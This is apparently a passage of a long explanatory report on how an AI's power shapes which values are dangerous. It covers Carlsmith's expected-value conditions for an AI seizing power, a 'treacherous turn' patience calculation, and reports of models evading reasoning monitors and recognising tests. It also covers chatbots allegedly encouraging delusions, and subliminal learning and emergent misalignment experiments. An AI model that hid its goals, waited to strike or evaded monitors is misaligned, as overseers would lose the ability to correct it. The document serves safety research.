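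Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The donations count against this prediction, since donors gave up money and the canvassers were professionals. But nobody could lose more than a pound, and people who give to a children's charity may feel that they got what they wanted. A better test would involve a large loss, such as signing over a house, but no ethics committee would approve it.

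### Alleged harm through conversation

Several American states say that an AI has already hurt people by talking to them. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. As Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

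The states still have to prove these allegations, but neither side thinks ChatGPT needed a body to do what the complaints describe. If the allegations are true, its power in these cases came from the people who trusted it and acted on what it wrote.

Neither the lawsuits nor the persuasion experiments are evidence of malevolence. In the experiments, the AI systems argued for whatever the researchers told them to, including gifts to a children's charity. The states accuse a company of selling an unsafe product, and a product can be unsafe without wanting anyone to suffer. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users might encourage a delusion for the same reason that it praises a bad poem. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that the harm from such flattery surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had expected had not happened. These cases show how a system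 can harm people through speech, but they don't show what a system that hated its users would have said to them.

### Borrowed power

An agent can sometimes get what it lacks from someone else. Carlsmith's argument about dangerous AI concerns systems with advanced capability, the ability to make and carry out plans, and an understanding of how gaining power would help them. A system with only the first could still contribute to a catastrophe if a person supplied the other two.

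Stuxnet, a computer program that sabotaged centrifuges in an Iranian nuclear plant, had no goals and made no plans. People chose the target, studied the equipment and got the program into the plant. A more capable AI could play the same role in a much larger attack. It might design a weapon, find weaknesses in a power grid or write ten thousand letters to voters, while its user decided what to do and when.

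Even if a person and an AI can together plan and act, and so have everything that Carlsmith worries about, it matters which of those abilities each one supplies. The police can investigate a person, and a conspirator who directs an AI has to communicate with it, which may leave evidence. One person can also direct only so many systems. An AI that does its own planning wouldn't have that limit, so it could be harder to stop. But a person with a powerful tool could become a threat sooner, because the tool doesn't need to be able to plan.

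When a person uses an AI's skill, any harm mostly reflects the person's values. The AI's values matter only if they affect whether it helps. A system that cares about people might refuse to write the letters, while an indifferent one would write them for anybody, which can be enough for a disaster if the user is malevolent.

An AI with aims of its own can also gain power by getting people to act for it. A system that can't move money can ask a user to move it. Whether the user agrees depends on how convincing the request is and whether they have any reason to refuse, so a company that wants to keep a system weak has to consider the people it interacts with as well as its software permissions.

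### Many weak agents

A single voter almost never decides an election, but a million voters who agree often do. Similarly, AI systems that each have little influence can have a lot together if they agree.

Suppose that each copy of a chatbot can add or take away one hundredth of a good day, perhaps by giving slightly better or worse advice about sleep. Its influence is 0.02 good days, a five-hundredth of the prisoner's influence with his letter. If a million copies are all kind, they add

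1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 good days.

If they are all malevolent, they take away 10,000. Their combined influence is therefore 20,000 good days, which is 2,000 times the prisoner's.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each copy is kind or malevolent. Most of the effects cancel out, and the typical total is only about

√1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10 good days,

in one direction or the other. A million weak agents with the same values can therefore matter about a thousand times as much as a million weak agents with random ones. This is a reason to worry more about AI systems than about equally weak people. People differ, but copies of a model come from the same training, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them.

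People can still get hurt when the effects cancel out in total. In the coin-toss case, about half a million copies still make people's lives worse, and those people aren't helped by other users sleeping better. Effects also don't always add up this neatly. A thousand pieces of bad advice might do a thousand small harms, while a thousand extra votes might have no effect or might change the government.

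*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the general problem as a gap between two quantities:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

Here C_AI is the capability of AI systems at time t to bring about serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to monitor and stop them. The gap grows whenever AI capability grows faster than control. The formula is schematic, since neither quantity has a unit, but it shows that a system can get out of hand without being better than people at everything. Fairly limited systems can be hard to control if there are enough of them, or if they are connected to important decisions. For example, nobody can check chatbots' advice by reading every conversation when there are a hundred million a day.

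Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies now have to take some account of ordinary people because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI systems gradually replace people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people. No single replacement, such as a company swapping its accountants for software, would look like a disaster, but the changes could reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need workers could lobby for laws that workers would oppose.

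On this argument, each AI might be weak and well-behaved, and nobody would have to be malevolent. The danger would come from what the systems do together and from what people stop doing.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this would happen if developers could make each system do what its designers intend at little extra cost. His doubt seems reasonable, because people with loyal and capable AI advisers could ask them whether a new law would leave them worse off, and what to do about it. But such advice may not help people who have no say over any powerful system. A loyal adviser can tell a redundant accountant how he is losing influence without giving him a way to get it back. Even people who still have influence may be unable to stop competing. If every company expects its rivals to replace their workers with AI, each may do the same, although all of them would prefer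 that nobody did.

The disagreement is partly about how much the values of individually weak systems matter. If Greenblatt is right, enough systems that really served people could prevent the loss of control, so their values matter a great deal. People would also have to keep some power if Kulveit and colleagues are right, because good values in each system would not be enough.

### How rare complete powerlessness is

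To describe a hater who could do nothing to anyone, Benn had to make him unable to move or speak. If the man could blink, he could lie in answer to a nurse's questions. Very few people are that powerless, and most of them are seriously ill.

An AI model has no influence while nobody runs it, or while nobody reads its output and no other program uses that output. Almost any system that a company offers to the public has some influence, because people use it to help them decide things, even if only what to cook. There is still a limit on how much such a system's values can matter, but the limit is above zero.

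The claim that an agent without power does no harm therefore applies to fewer agents than it seems to. It is often more useful to apply it to particular harms. A chatbot with no laboratory and no knowledge of chemistry can't make a nerve agent, whatever its values. The same chatbot may be able to persuade a lonely man to stop taking his medicine, since that requires only his trust and a few evenings of his time.

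## How the amount of power changes which values are dangerous

Which values are dangerous depends on how much power an agent has. A malevolent agent with no power does no harm, but once an agent has some power, values that aren't malevolent can also lead it to do a lot of harm. For example, a chatbot that persuades a lonely man to stop taking his medicine may only be trying to please him.

### Harm without hatred

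The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) wrote in the New York Times that the problem is a machine that pursues an objective people gave it and can use more information and look further ahead than they can. He thinks Hollywood has instead taught people to fear a humanoid robot that becomes conscious and decides to hate them. The more intelligent a machine is, the more likely it is to achieve its objective, which is bad if the objective is wrong.

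In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) says that AI research has always followed a "standard model" in which designers build systems to optimise a fixed, known objective. He expects this model to become untenable in the real world because objectives are so hard to specify completely and correctly. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about the true objective.

Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to shorten its waiting list. If the system can only draft letters to patients, it might write slightly discouraging ones. If it controls the list, it could remove the people whose treatment would take longest, and some of them might die. The system has the same objective in both cases and no dislike of patients in either.

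The Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking making a similar point, that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but will flood an anthill that is in the way. A hiker who cares just as little about ants will only step on a few.

### An alien who wanted gold

The blogger Curtis Yarvin, writing as Mencius Moldbug, invented an alien called Fnargl to work out what an indifferent ruler would do. Fnargl plans to spend a thousand years on Earth and leave with as much gold as possible. He cares about people roughly as much as people care about bacteria. Nobody can hurt him, and he can kill anyone anywhere by snapping his fingers. But he has no other powers, and he can't walk, so somebody has to carry him.

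Fnargl would get the most gold by letting people run a normal economy and taxing it. If he sent everyone to the gold mines, no one would be left to cook the miners' porridge or build excavators to help them dig faster. Yarvin thinks Fnargl would also want fair courts and predictable taxes, because people work better when they aren't feuding or frightened. He would even allow a free press, since no newspaper could do anything to him.

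We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose people would produce 100 tonnes of gold a year if he took none of it, and that they work less as the tax rate t rises, so that they produce 100 × (1 − t). Fnargl's revenue is then

100 × t × (1 − t),

which is highest when t is one half. People produce 50 tonnes, he takes 25, and they keep 25. He lets them keep half of what they produce because he would get less if he took more.

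Even so, Fnargl would be a poor guardian. He protects people only because they produce gold, so he has no reason to feed a retired teacher unless her children would work less if she starved. In his last few years on Earth, he would also have less and less reason to repair the roads.

The bigger problem is that Fnargl may stop needing people. Suppose someone invents robots that could use the same land and energy to produce 40 tonnes a year. He would now get 15 tonnes more by replacing people than by taxing them. He cares about them as much as before, but he no longer has a reason to keep them alive.

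Many real organisations are a little like Fnargl. A company may care only about profit, but it usually has to make something people want to buy. People with very different aims also tend to need the same roads, courts and power stations, so they can cooperate for years without finding out how much their values differ. These differences still matter, but they have had little effect because almost everyone depends on other people. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will weaken that dependence.

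Katja Grace of AI Impacts observes that even particularly evil people usually don't do anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. She suggests that incentives can keep agents with quite a wide range of values acting in line with what most people want, but that the range is probably smaller for more capable creatures, such as advanced AI.

### When seizing power is worth the risk

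Under Carlsmith's framework for working out when an AI's incentives would favour seizing power, the AI has to be able to make plans and see how power would help it. It also has to care about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may not have time to hack into extra computers.

An AI that meets these conditions compares its best way of seizing power with its best alternative, such as continuing to do its job. Apart from the chance of success, four things affect the choice:

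- Satisfaction is how good the best alternative is from the AI's point of view.
- Ambition is how much it values the power it would get.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there.
- Failure aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about 10 million dollars. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would have to lie and spend her life on the run. Her decision depends on her scruples and on how much she likes her job, wants the money and fears prison.

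To see how these fit together, let S be the value of success to the agent, after subtracting for anything it dislikes doing along the way. Let F be the value of failure, C the value of cooperating and p the chance of success. The agent will try to seize power if

p × S + (1 − p) × F > C,

which means that p has to be greater than

(C − F) / (S − F).

Suppose the agent values success at 100, failure at 0 and cooperation at 10. It will then try if its chance of success is above 10%. The next table changes one number at a time.

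| Situation | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| Success 100, failure 0, cooperation 10 | 10% |
| The agent likes its job more, so cooperation is worth 50 | 50% |
| It dreads being caught, so failure is worth −100 | 55% |
| It hates lying, so success is worth only 40 | 25% |

The numbers are invented, but they show several ways to make an agent less likely to seize power. Carlsmith calls shaping what an AI wants "motivation control" and shaping what it can do "option control". Societies use both to prevent theft. Parents teach their children that stealing is wrong and also lock their doors. He thinks people who work on AI safety have focused too much on the extremes, such as an AI that could be trusted with any amount of power.

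For an indifferent agent, getting rich legally may be one of the best alternatives to war. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its services and buy as many as it could afford, whereas a war would be expensive and it might lose. This is a good reason to expect an agent with moderate power to cooperate, but a weaker reason to expect it of a much stronger one. The Neanderthals died out even though early humans could have traded with them instead of competing.

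Under this framework, an AI with overwhelming power may try to take over even if it only slightly prefers ruling the world to the alternative. If it is almost certain to succeed, the risk of failure hardly deters it, and if it has many ways to take over, it can probably find one that doesn't violate its scruples. Suppose an AI values success at 100, failure at 0, and cooperation at 99. It would be very content to cooperate, but it would still attempt a takeover if its chance of success were 99.5%, because the attempt would have an expected value of 99.5.

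That makes a lot depend on how easy a takeover would be. Carlsmith considers an AI whose only task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose it is already 99% sure of this, controlling the world would make it 99.9% sure, and people would destroy the paperclip if it tried and failed. It should try only if

p × 0.999 > 0.99,

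or if its chance of success is above about 99.1%. Even a 1% risk of failure would put it off. Carlsmith thinks the traditional argument for AI catastrophe relies heavily on the assumption that a superintelligent AI could take over very easily, and that its incentives are much less clear without that assumption.

### An agent that wants the harm itself

A malevolent agent needs much less power to be dangerous than an indifferent one does. It has a reason to hurt people even when it gains nothing else, whereas an indifferent agent has a reason to hurt them only when doing so serves some other goal.

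Imagine an AI system that answers patients' questions for a clinic. It values keeping its job at 10 and being shut down at 0. If it is indifferent to patients, it gains nothing by giving one of them harmful advice, and it might get caught. But suppose it is malevolent and values the patient's suffering at 5. If it gets away with the bad advice, it gets 15 in total, so it will give that advice if

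p × 15 > 10,

where p is now its chance of getting away with it. It would need a chance above two thirds, which may not be hard to find in a busy clinic.

Malevolence also makes an agent harder to deter from seizing power. In the first example, failure was worth 0 and the agent needed a 10% chance of success. But a failed uprising still hurts people, so a malevolent agent might value it at 5, which would lower the chance of success it needed to about 5%. If it also hated helping people so much that cooperation was worth only 2, it would attack even if it were certain to lose, and threatening to shut it down would not deter it. A more patient malevolent agent might behave well until it was strong enough to do more damage.

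| Power | Indifferent agent | Malevolent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low: it can talk to a few people | Does some harm through carelessness, but seldom has a reason to hurt anyone | Hurts people when it can get away with it |
| Middling: it runs a large company but needs staff and customers | Mostly cooperates, and cuts corners when others bear the cost | Has to cooperate too, but will pay something to make people suffer |
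| Overwhelming: it needs nobody and nobody can stop it | Takes whatever it can use, even if everyone dies as a result | May keep people alive in order to hurt them |

The danger from indifference grows most as an agent gains power. A shop assistant who doesn't care about customers is a nuisance, but an indifferent agent with overwhelming power could kill everyone. A malevolent shop assistant is already dangerous. Malevolence may still be worse than indifference in an agent with overwhelming power, because an agent that enjoys suffering has a reason to keep people alive to suffer. If Fnargl had wanted misery instead of gold, he would have been dangerous to people from his first day, long before the robots were invented.

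### Malevolent people in power

Human history offers some evidence of how power affects the harm malevolent agents do. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that malevolent people are unlikely to have much effect on the long-term future without power, but that they often gain it. They cite psychologist Robert Hare's remark that psychopaths who become serial killers ruin families, while those in business, politics and religion ruin economies and societies.

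Hitler, Stalin and Mao are the main examples of malevolent people who gained great power. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Hitler had the people who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and ordered a film of their deaths. A man with the same tastes and an ordinary job might have beaten his wife or tortured animals, which would have been terrible for his victims, but he couldn't have started a world war.

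Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" for people who score very highly on at least some of four traits:

- Machiavellianism, or manipulating people for one's own ends
- narcissism, or an inflated sense of one's own importance
- psychopathy, which includes callousness and a lack of guilt
- sadism, or pleasure in other people's pain

Only sadism clearly involves wanting others to be harmed. The other three traits are at least as close to indifference, so it's hard to say how much of the damage came from malevolence in the strict sense. Tens of millions of people starved during Mao's Great Leap Forward, for example, but a ruler can let a famine continue without wanting people to suffer.

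It is also unclear how much a ruler's personality matters. Althaus and Baumann grant that political instability or extremist ideologies might explain these atrocities better than personality does, and that historians may notice cruel traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. But they point out that some people who came to power in fairly autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, used their power much better. They also cite a study that found American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. Neither point is conclusive, but it would be surprising if personality made no difference in a system where one person can order a purge.

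Values and power are also correlated in people. Althaus and Baumann suggest that people with malevolent traits may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, because these traits often come with an obsession with power or fame. A country that chose its rulers by lottery might get fewer tyrants than one where the most ambitious people compete for power.

The most dangerous malevolent people may also be the hardest to identify. Standard measures of psychopathy include impulsiveness, but an impulsive person is likely to be imprisoned before he can enter government. Althaus and Baumann worry more about someone who is cruel, manipulative and self-controlled, and who has never had a reason to see a psychiatrist. They want researchers to develop tests that are harder to cheat, perhaps based on what former colleagues say, because such a person can lie on a questionnaire.

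Even Stalin needed generals, guards and farmers, and he eventually died. In Althaus and Baumann's worst case, obedient AI replaces the people a dictator needs, and some future technology keeps him alive. His subjects would be in the same position as Fnargl's after the robots arrived, except that this dictator might also enjoy hurting them.

### Whether small differences in values matter

Most people who worry about AI fear that its values will be close to ours but not quite right, rather than that it will have Stalin's values. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted. Aliens who shared all our values except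 our dislike of boredom might find one perfect experience and replay it forever.

A simple model shows why the danger of an AI's values would depend on its power. Suppose a good society needs both pleasure and variety, and we score a society by multiplying the two. People divide 100 units of resources equally between pleasure and variety, which gives a score of 50 × 50 = 2,500. An AI that cares only about pleasure then moves as many units as it can from variety to pleasure.

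| Units the AI can move | Pleasure × variety | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 × 50 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 51 × 49 | 2,499 |
| 40 | 90 × 10 | 900 |
| 50 | 100 × 0 | 0 |

With a little power, the AI does too little damage for anyone to notice anything wrong with its values, but with complete power it destroys everything the score measures.

Grace thinks leaving out a value entirely is the wrong kind of mistake to worry about. She argues that you could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose looks nothing like a normal one. But AI systems that learn faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and a person trying to write down all human values from memory might leave out boredom. An AI that learned values from many examples would be more likely to get their proportions slightly wrong.

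In the simple model, an AI that cared about both things but gave pleasure too much weight might choose a split of 60 to 40. Even if the AI had complete power, the score would be 2,400, a loss of only 4%. *On the fragility of values* makes the related argument that values are fragile when someone is first trying to define them, but reasonably robust once fully spelled out.

Grace adds that people's values differ too, and would probably still differ after a lot of reflection. If an AI's values were no further from yours than your neighbour's are, you would have no more reason to fear a future it controlled than one your neighbour controlled, though you might have reason to fear both. So an AI's values don't have to match yours exactly to be as good as what you could otherwise expect.

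Her argument works best if training gives an AI roughly the intended values. She concedes that training might instead produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have those values, while its real values could be almost anything. An image of a face can't pretend to have features it lacks, so the success of face generators is little evidence about this risk.

In Carlsmith's framework, the fragility of values also affects how an AI would feel about a future that people controlled. If small differences in values matter enormously, people would find the AI's ideal future nearly worthless, and the AI would think the same of theirs. That could be why cooperation was worth only 10 in the first example. If small differences matter little, the AI might value a future run by people at 90, and it would then need a 90% chance of success before trying to take over.

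Whether values are fragile matters most for an AI with moderate power. An AI that could take over with almost no risk might do so for a small improvement either way. Carlsmith suggests that even a very virtuous AI might then see some reason to take control, unless it objected to taking control in itself. Fragility would still affect how bad the result was for everyone else.

He also questions how often anyone would pursue a set of values so single-mindedly. An AI might get 99% of what it wanted from a small share of the world's resources and have little reason to fight for the rest. Paperclips may be a misleading example, because they are so far from anything people value. It is much less obvious that an AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty or helpfulness would do something catastrophic.

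### Harm by mistake

A powerful agent can do harm by competently pursuing what it wants, but it can also do harm because it is confused. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how often AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing and how often they fail unpredictably.

They used a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Imagine weighing 100 grams of flour several times. One kitchen scale always shows 110 grams, so it has a bias of 10, no variance and an error of 100. Another shows 90 half the time and 110 the other half, so it has no bias, a variance of 100 and the same error. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as

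variance / error,

which is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second. An AI that consistently pursued the wrong goal would be like the first scale.

The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were recent models in mid-2025. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing bugs in real software, and answering questions such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. Each model usually answered each question at least 30 times. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked one of the questions about disconnection.

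The clearest result was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were noticeably less consistent.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

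Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM objects that the paper's measure of incoherence describes the mix of errors, not their number. A superhuman system that almost never failed would count as highly incoherent if its few failures were random, while a broken one that always gave the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. He also points out that small models may be biased because they lack ability rather than because they have bad aims. The researchers accepted some of the criticism. They agreed that they had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI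 and said they would make clear that they had studied only one kind of coherence.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about longer reasoning. A short chain of reasoning may support only one or two of a question's possible answers, while a longer one could make a plausible case for several. If so, the pattern might come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models.

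The experiments are also a poor test for malevolence or deception, because the researchers had to measure every error against a clear right answer. They note that bias can come from a failure to learn the training objective or from an objective that differs from what the designers intended. They think there was little of the second kind in their tasks but, like Russell, they worry that it would dominate in more capable systems whose designers chose a poor objective.

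Incoherence does limit an agent's power to carry out a plan. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes a rule of thumb from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers:

effective capability ≈ total capability × fraction applied coherently.

By this rule, a malevolent agent that kept losing track of its plans would be less dangerous than a focused one. But if its total capability grew tenfold while the fraction it used coherently halved, it would still be five times as effective as before. AI companies are also trying hard to build systems that can work on one task for a long time.

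Good values do little to prevent accidents. If a reactor's operator forgets about it, it melts down whether he is kind or indifferent. But a kind operator who knew he was forgetful would ask a colleague to watch the dials with him, while an indifferent one might not bother unless his own safety were at risk.

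## Why the values of a weak AI may matter before it is strong

A chatbot that can talk to only a few people can't do much harm, but its developers may let a later version run a company's accounts. Some people who work on AI safety therefore want developers to examine a system's values while it is still weak. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable.
2. The values a system has now may last until it is strong, or pass to stronger systems.
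3. Bad values are easier to find and correct while a system is weak.

They conclude that a weak system's values matter now, even if it harms nobody.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the risk from existing models was "low" but that he was worried AI might soon become able to improve itself, according to the news site MyJoyOnline. Together, these beliefs make it attractive to argue that an AI's values may matter while it is still weak. Hubinger also put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him admitting that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

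The risk can be low now and high within ten years if it grows. Suppose it doubles every year and adds up to about 10% over the decade. It would then be about 0.01% in the first year and 5% in the tenth. A developer who waited for the yearly risk to pass 1% before working on values would start in the eighth year. These yearly figures are invented, and Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases. Still, the example shows why someone might work on a problem before it is very dangerous.

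### How fast AI systems are gaining power

The first premise is the easiest to support. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had matched human performance, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

Other gains were smaller but still quick. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, a test of exploiting security flaws, the score rose from 30.3% to 42.4%. In November the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

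AI systems are also getting more opportunities to act. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advertises the model for filling in online forms and updating customer records, which it can do only if OpenAI's customers give it access to them.

A dangerous agent is usually kept harmless by something that other people maintain, such as a prison wall. But when an AI is harmless only because it lacks capability, its developers are working hard to remove that barrier by making it more capable.

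### An agent that waits

The prospect of stronger AI systems makes a weak system's values important only if those values last or affect the stronger systems in some way. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes the simplest way they could last. A weak AI with bad goals might behave well so that its developers don't shut it down or retrain it, then stop cooperating once it was too strong for anyone to stop. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". The AI's values would stay the same as its power grew.

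If an AI might hide bad values while it is weak, its good behaviour during that time is poor evidence of good values. A prisoner who means to find his brother as soon as he gets out has a reason to be polite to the parole board. Bostrom adds that if each smarter version of a system caused fewer accidents than the last, its developers might wrongly conclude that smarter systems are safer, just as the systems were becoming able to hide bad values.

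A treacherous turn requires a lot of an agent. The agent has to understand that people are watching and would change it if they knew what it wanted. It has to care about results far in the future, as in Carlsmith's framework, and consistently hide its goals. It also has to expect to become stronger with those goals intact.

A small calculation shows how much patience this takes. Suppose an AI can try to seize power only once, with a 1% chance of success now or a 50% chance in five years. Let k be the chance that its goals survive each year, multiplied by how much it values success a year later compared with success now. If failing costs it nothing extra, it will wait if

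k⁵ × 0.5 > 0.01,

which means that k has to be above about 0.46. An AI with a k of 0.5 would wait, and one with a k of 0.4 would try now. So even an agent that is fairly impatient, or fairly likely to lose its goals, may have reason to wait if it expects to become much stronger.

Frequent retraining lowers k, which makes a treacherous turn less likely. Retraining also gives an AI with bad goals a reason to act early, when it will probably fail. That could help its developers catch it, just as a prisoner who learns he is moving to a stronger prison tomorrow may try the door tonight and get caught.

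Many current systems are probably too inconsistent to carry out a plan like this. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, would be bad at it because its answers about being disconnected keep changing. A system that forgets each conversation would also have to decide to wait again in each new one, although an AI with stable goals might reliably do so.

There may therefore be a period, possibly a short one, when a system has values that people can detect but isn't yet good at hiding them. This is one of the better reasons for the third premise. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had reported similar abilities in GPT-6 Astra, but Finance.ua notes that they appeared in tests that pushed the model to get around its controls, and that OpenAI found no evidence of concealment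 in its ordinary reasoning. These results are signs of a growing ability to hide things, but they don't show that the models plan to do so.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

An AI's values could also outlast it by passing to another model. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described one way this can happen, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw out any reply that contained more than numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too, although its training examples never mentioned them. In other experiments, students picked up misalignment from a misaligned teacher's numbers, computer code or written reasoning.

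Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with other animals. Before training, the model Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal was. After training on 10,000 replies from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in as many as 50.4%. But the figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard instruction that had come before every training example.

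Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can carry a love of animals. As a language model works out its next word, it produces long lists of internal values called activations. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its activations in a roughly constant direction:

v = average activations with the instruction − average activations with a neutral one.

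The shift also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to write the same numbers learns nearly the same shift, and so acquires the love of cats too. When the researchers removed v from the teacher's activations, almost nothing passed to the student. Traits that the shift couldn't produce directly, such as a love of giraffes, didn't pass on either.

This mechanism depends on the two models being similar internally. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises the original result as showing that a student inherits the trait only if it shares a base model with its teacher. A base model is the general-purpose model that developers train further for a particular use. Blank and colleagues suggest that different models represent the same idea in different directions, so that one model's numbers don't produce the right shift in another.

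Later experiments found this condition to be less strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose starting weights and training data they could compare. (A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training.) When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students came to favour the animal more than any student in a comparison group did, and their preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% of students did so, and their preference typically rose by less than one point.

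A student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. In those experiments, Tang and colleagues found that sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. They also disagree with Nief and colleagues about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues saw it only when they trained a small add-on to the model, not when they adjusted all of the model's weights. Tang and colleagues found it after adjusting all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

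A fondness for wolves is harmless, so experiments with misaligned teachers are more relevant here. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained a model called Llama to give bad answers about medicine or sport. This teacher then trained fresh copies of the original model, either on ordinary requests about many topics or on maths problems. Where students learned from the teacher's answers to the ordinary requests, another AI first removed any that still looked misaligned. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. The students came in between:

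| How the student learned | Ordinary requests | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| It copied the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| It wrote its own answers and the teacher scored each word | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| It matched the teacher's probabilities for each next word | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Checking all the training data for bad advice would therefore not have kept these students from becoming misaligned. The choice of teacher mattered most, and the data affected how much of the teacher's misalignment the students acquired.

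The students that copied answers to ordinary requests inherited about two thirds of the teacher's extra misalignment. If a company trained each new model only in this way, and the fraction stayed the same, about 13% of the original problem would be left after five generations:

(2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13.

Askin and colleagues tested a single step rather than a chain, so their result is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a bad trait will fade unless something else strengthens it. Good values also passed on more completely than bad ones. Misaligned students trained by a well-behaved teacher returned nearly to their original behaviour, perhaps because the original models had already received a lot of safety training.

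### How little it takes to spoil a model

Subliminal learning needs a teacher that already has the trait. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed how easily a model can acquire bad traits in the first place. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, with answers that contained security flaws. The users in these examples hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. When the researchers then asked the model about other subjects, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. On a set of eight questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

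Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. In their tests, it didn't appear when they trained the model on secure code, or on the same flawed code in examples where the user asked for flaws for a good reason, such as teaching a security class. They proposed that a helpful assistant could have written the flawed code for the class, whereas secretly adding flaws to a stranger's program suggests bad intentions.

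Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results with bad advice about health, law and several other subjects. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Rewarding a model for wrong answers, instead of giving it examples to copy, also produced emergent misalignment.

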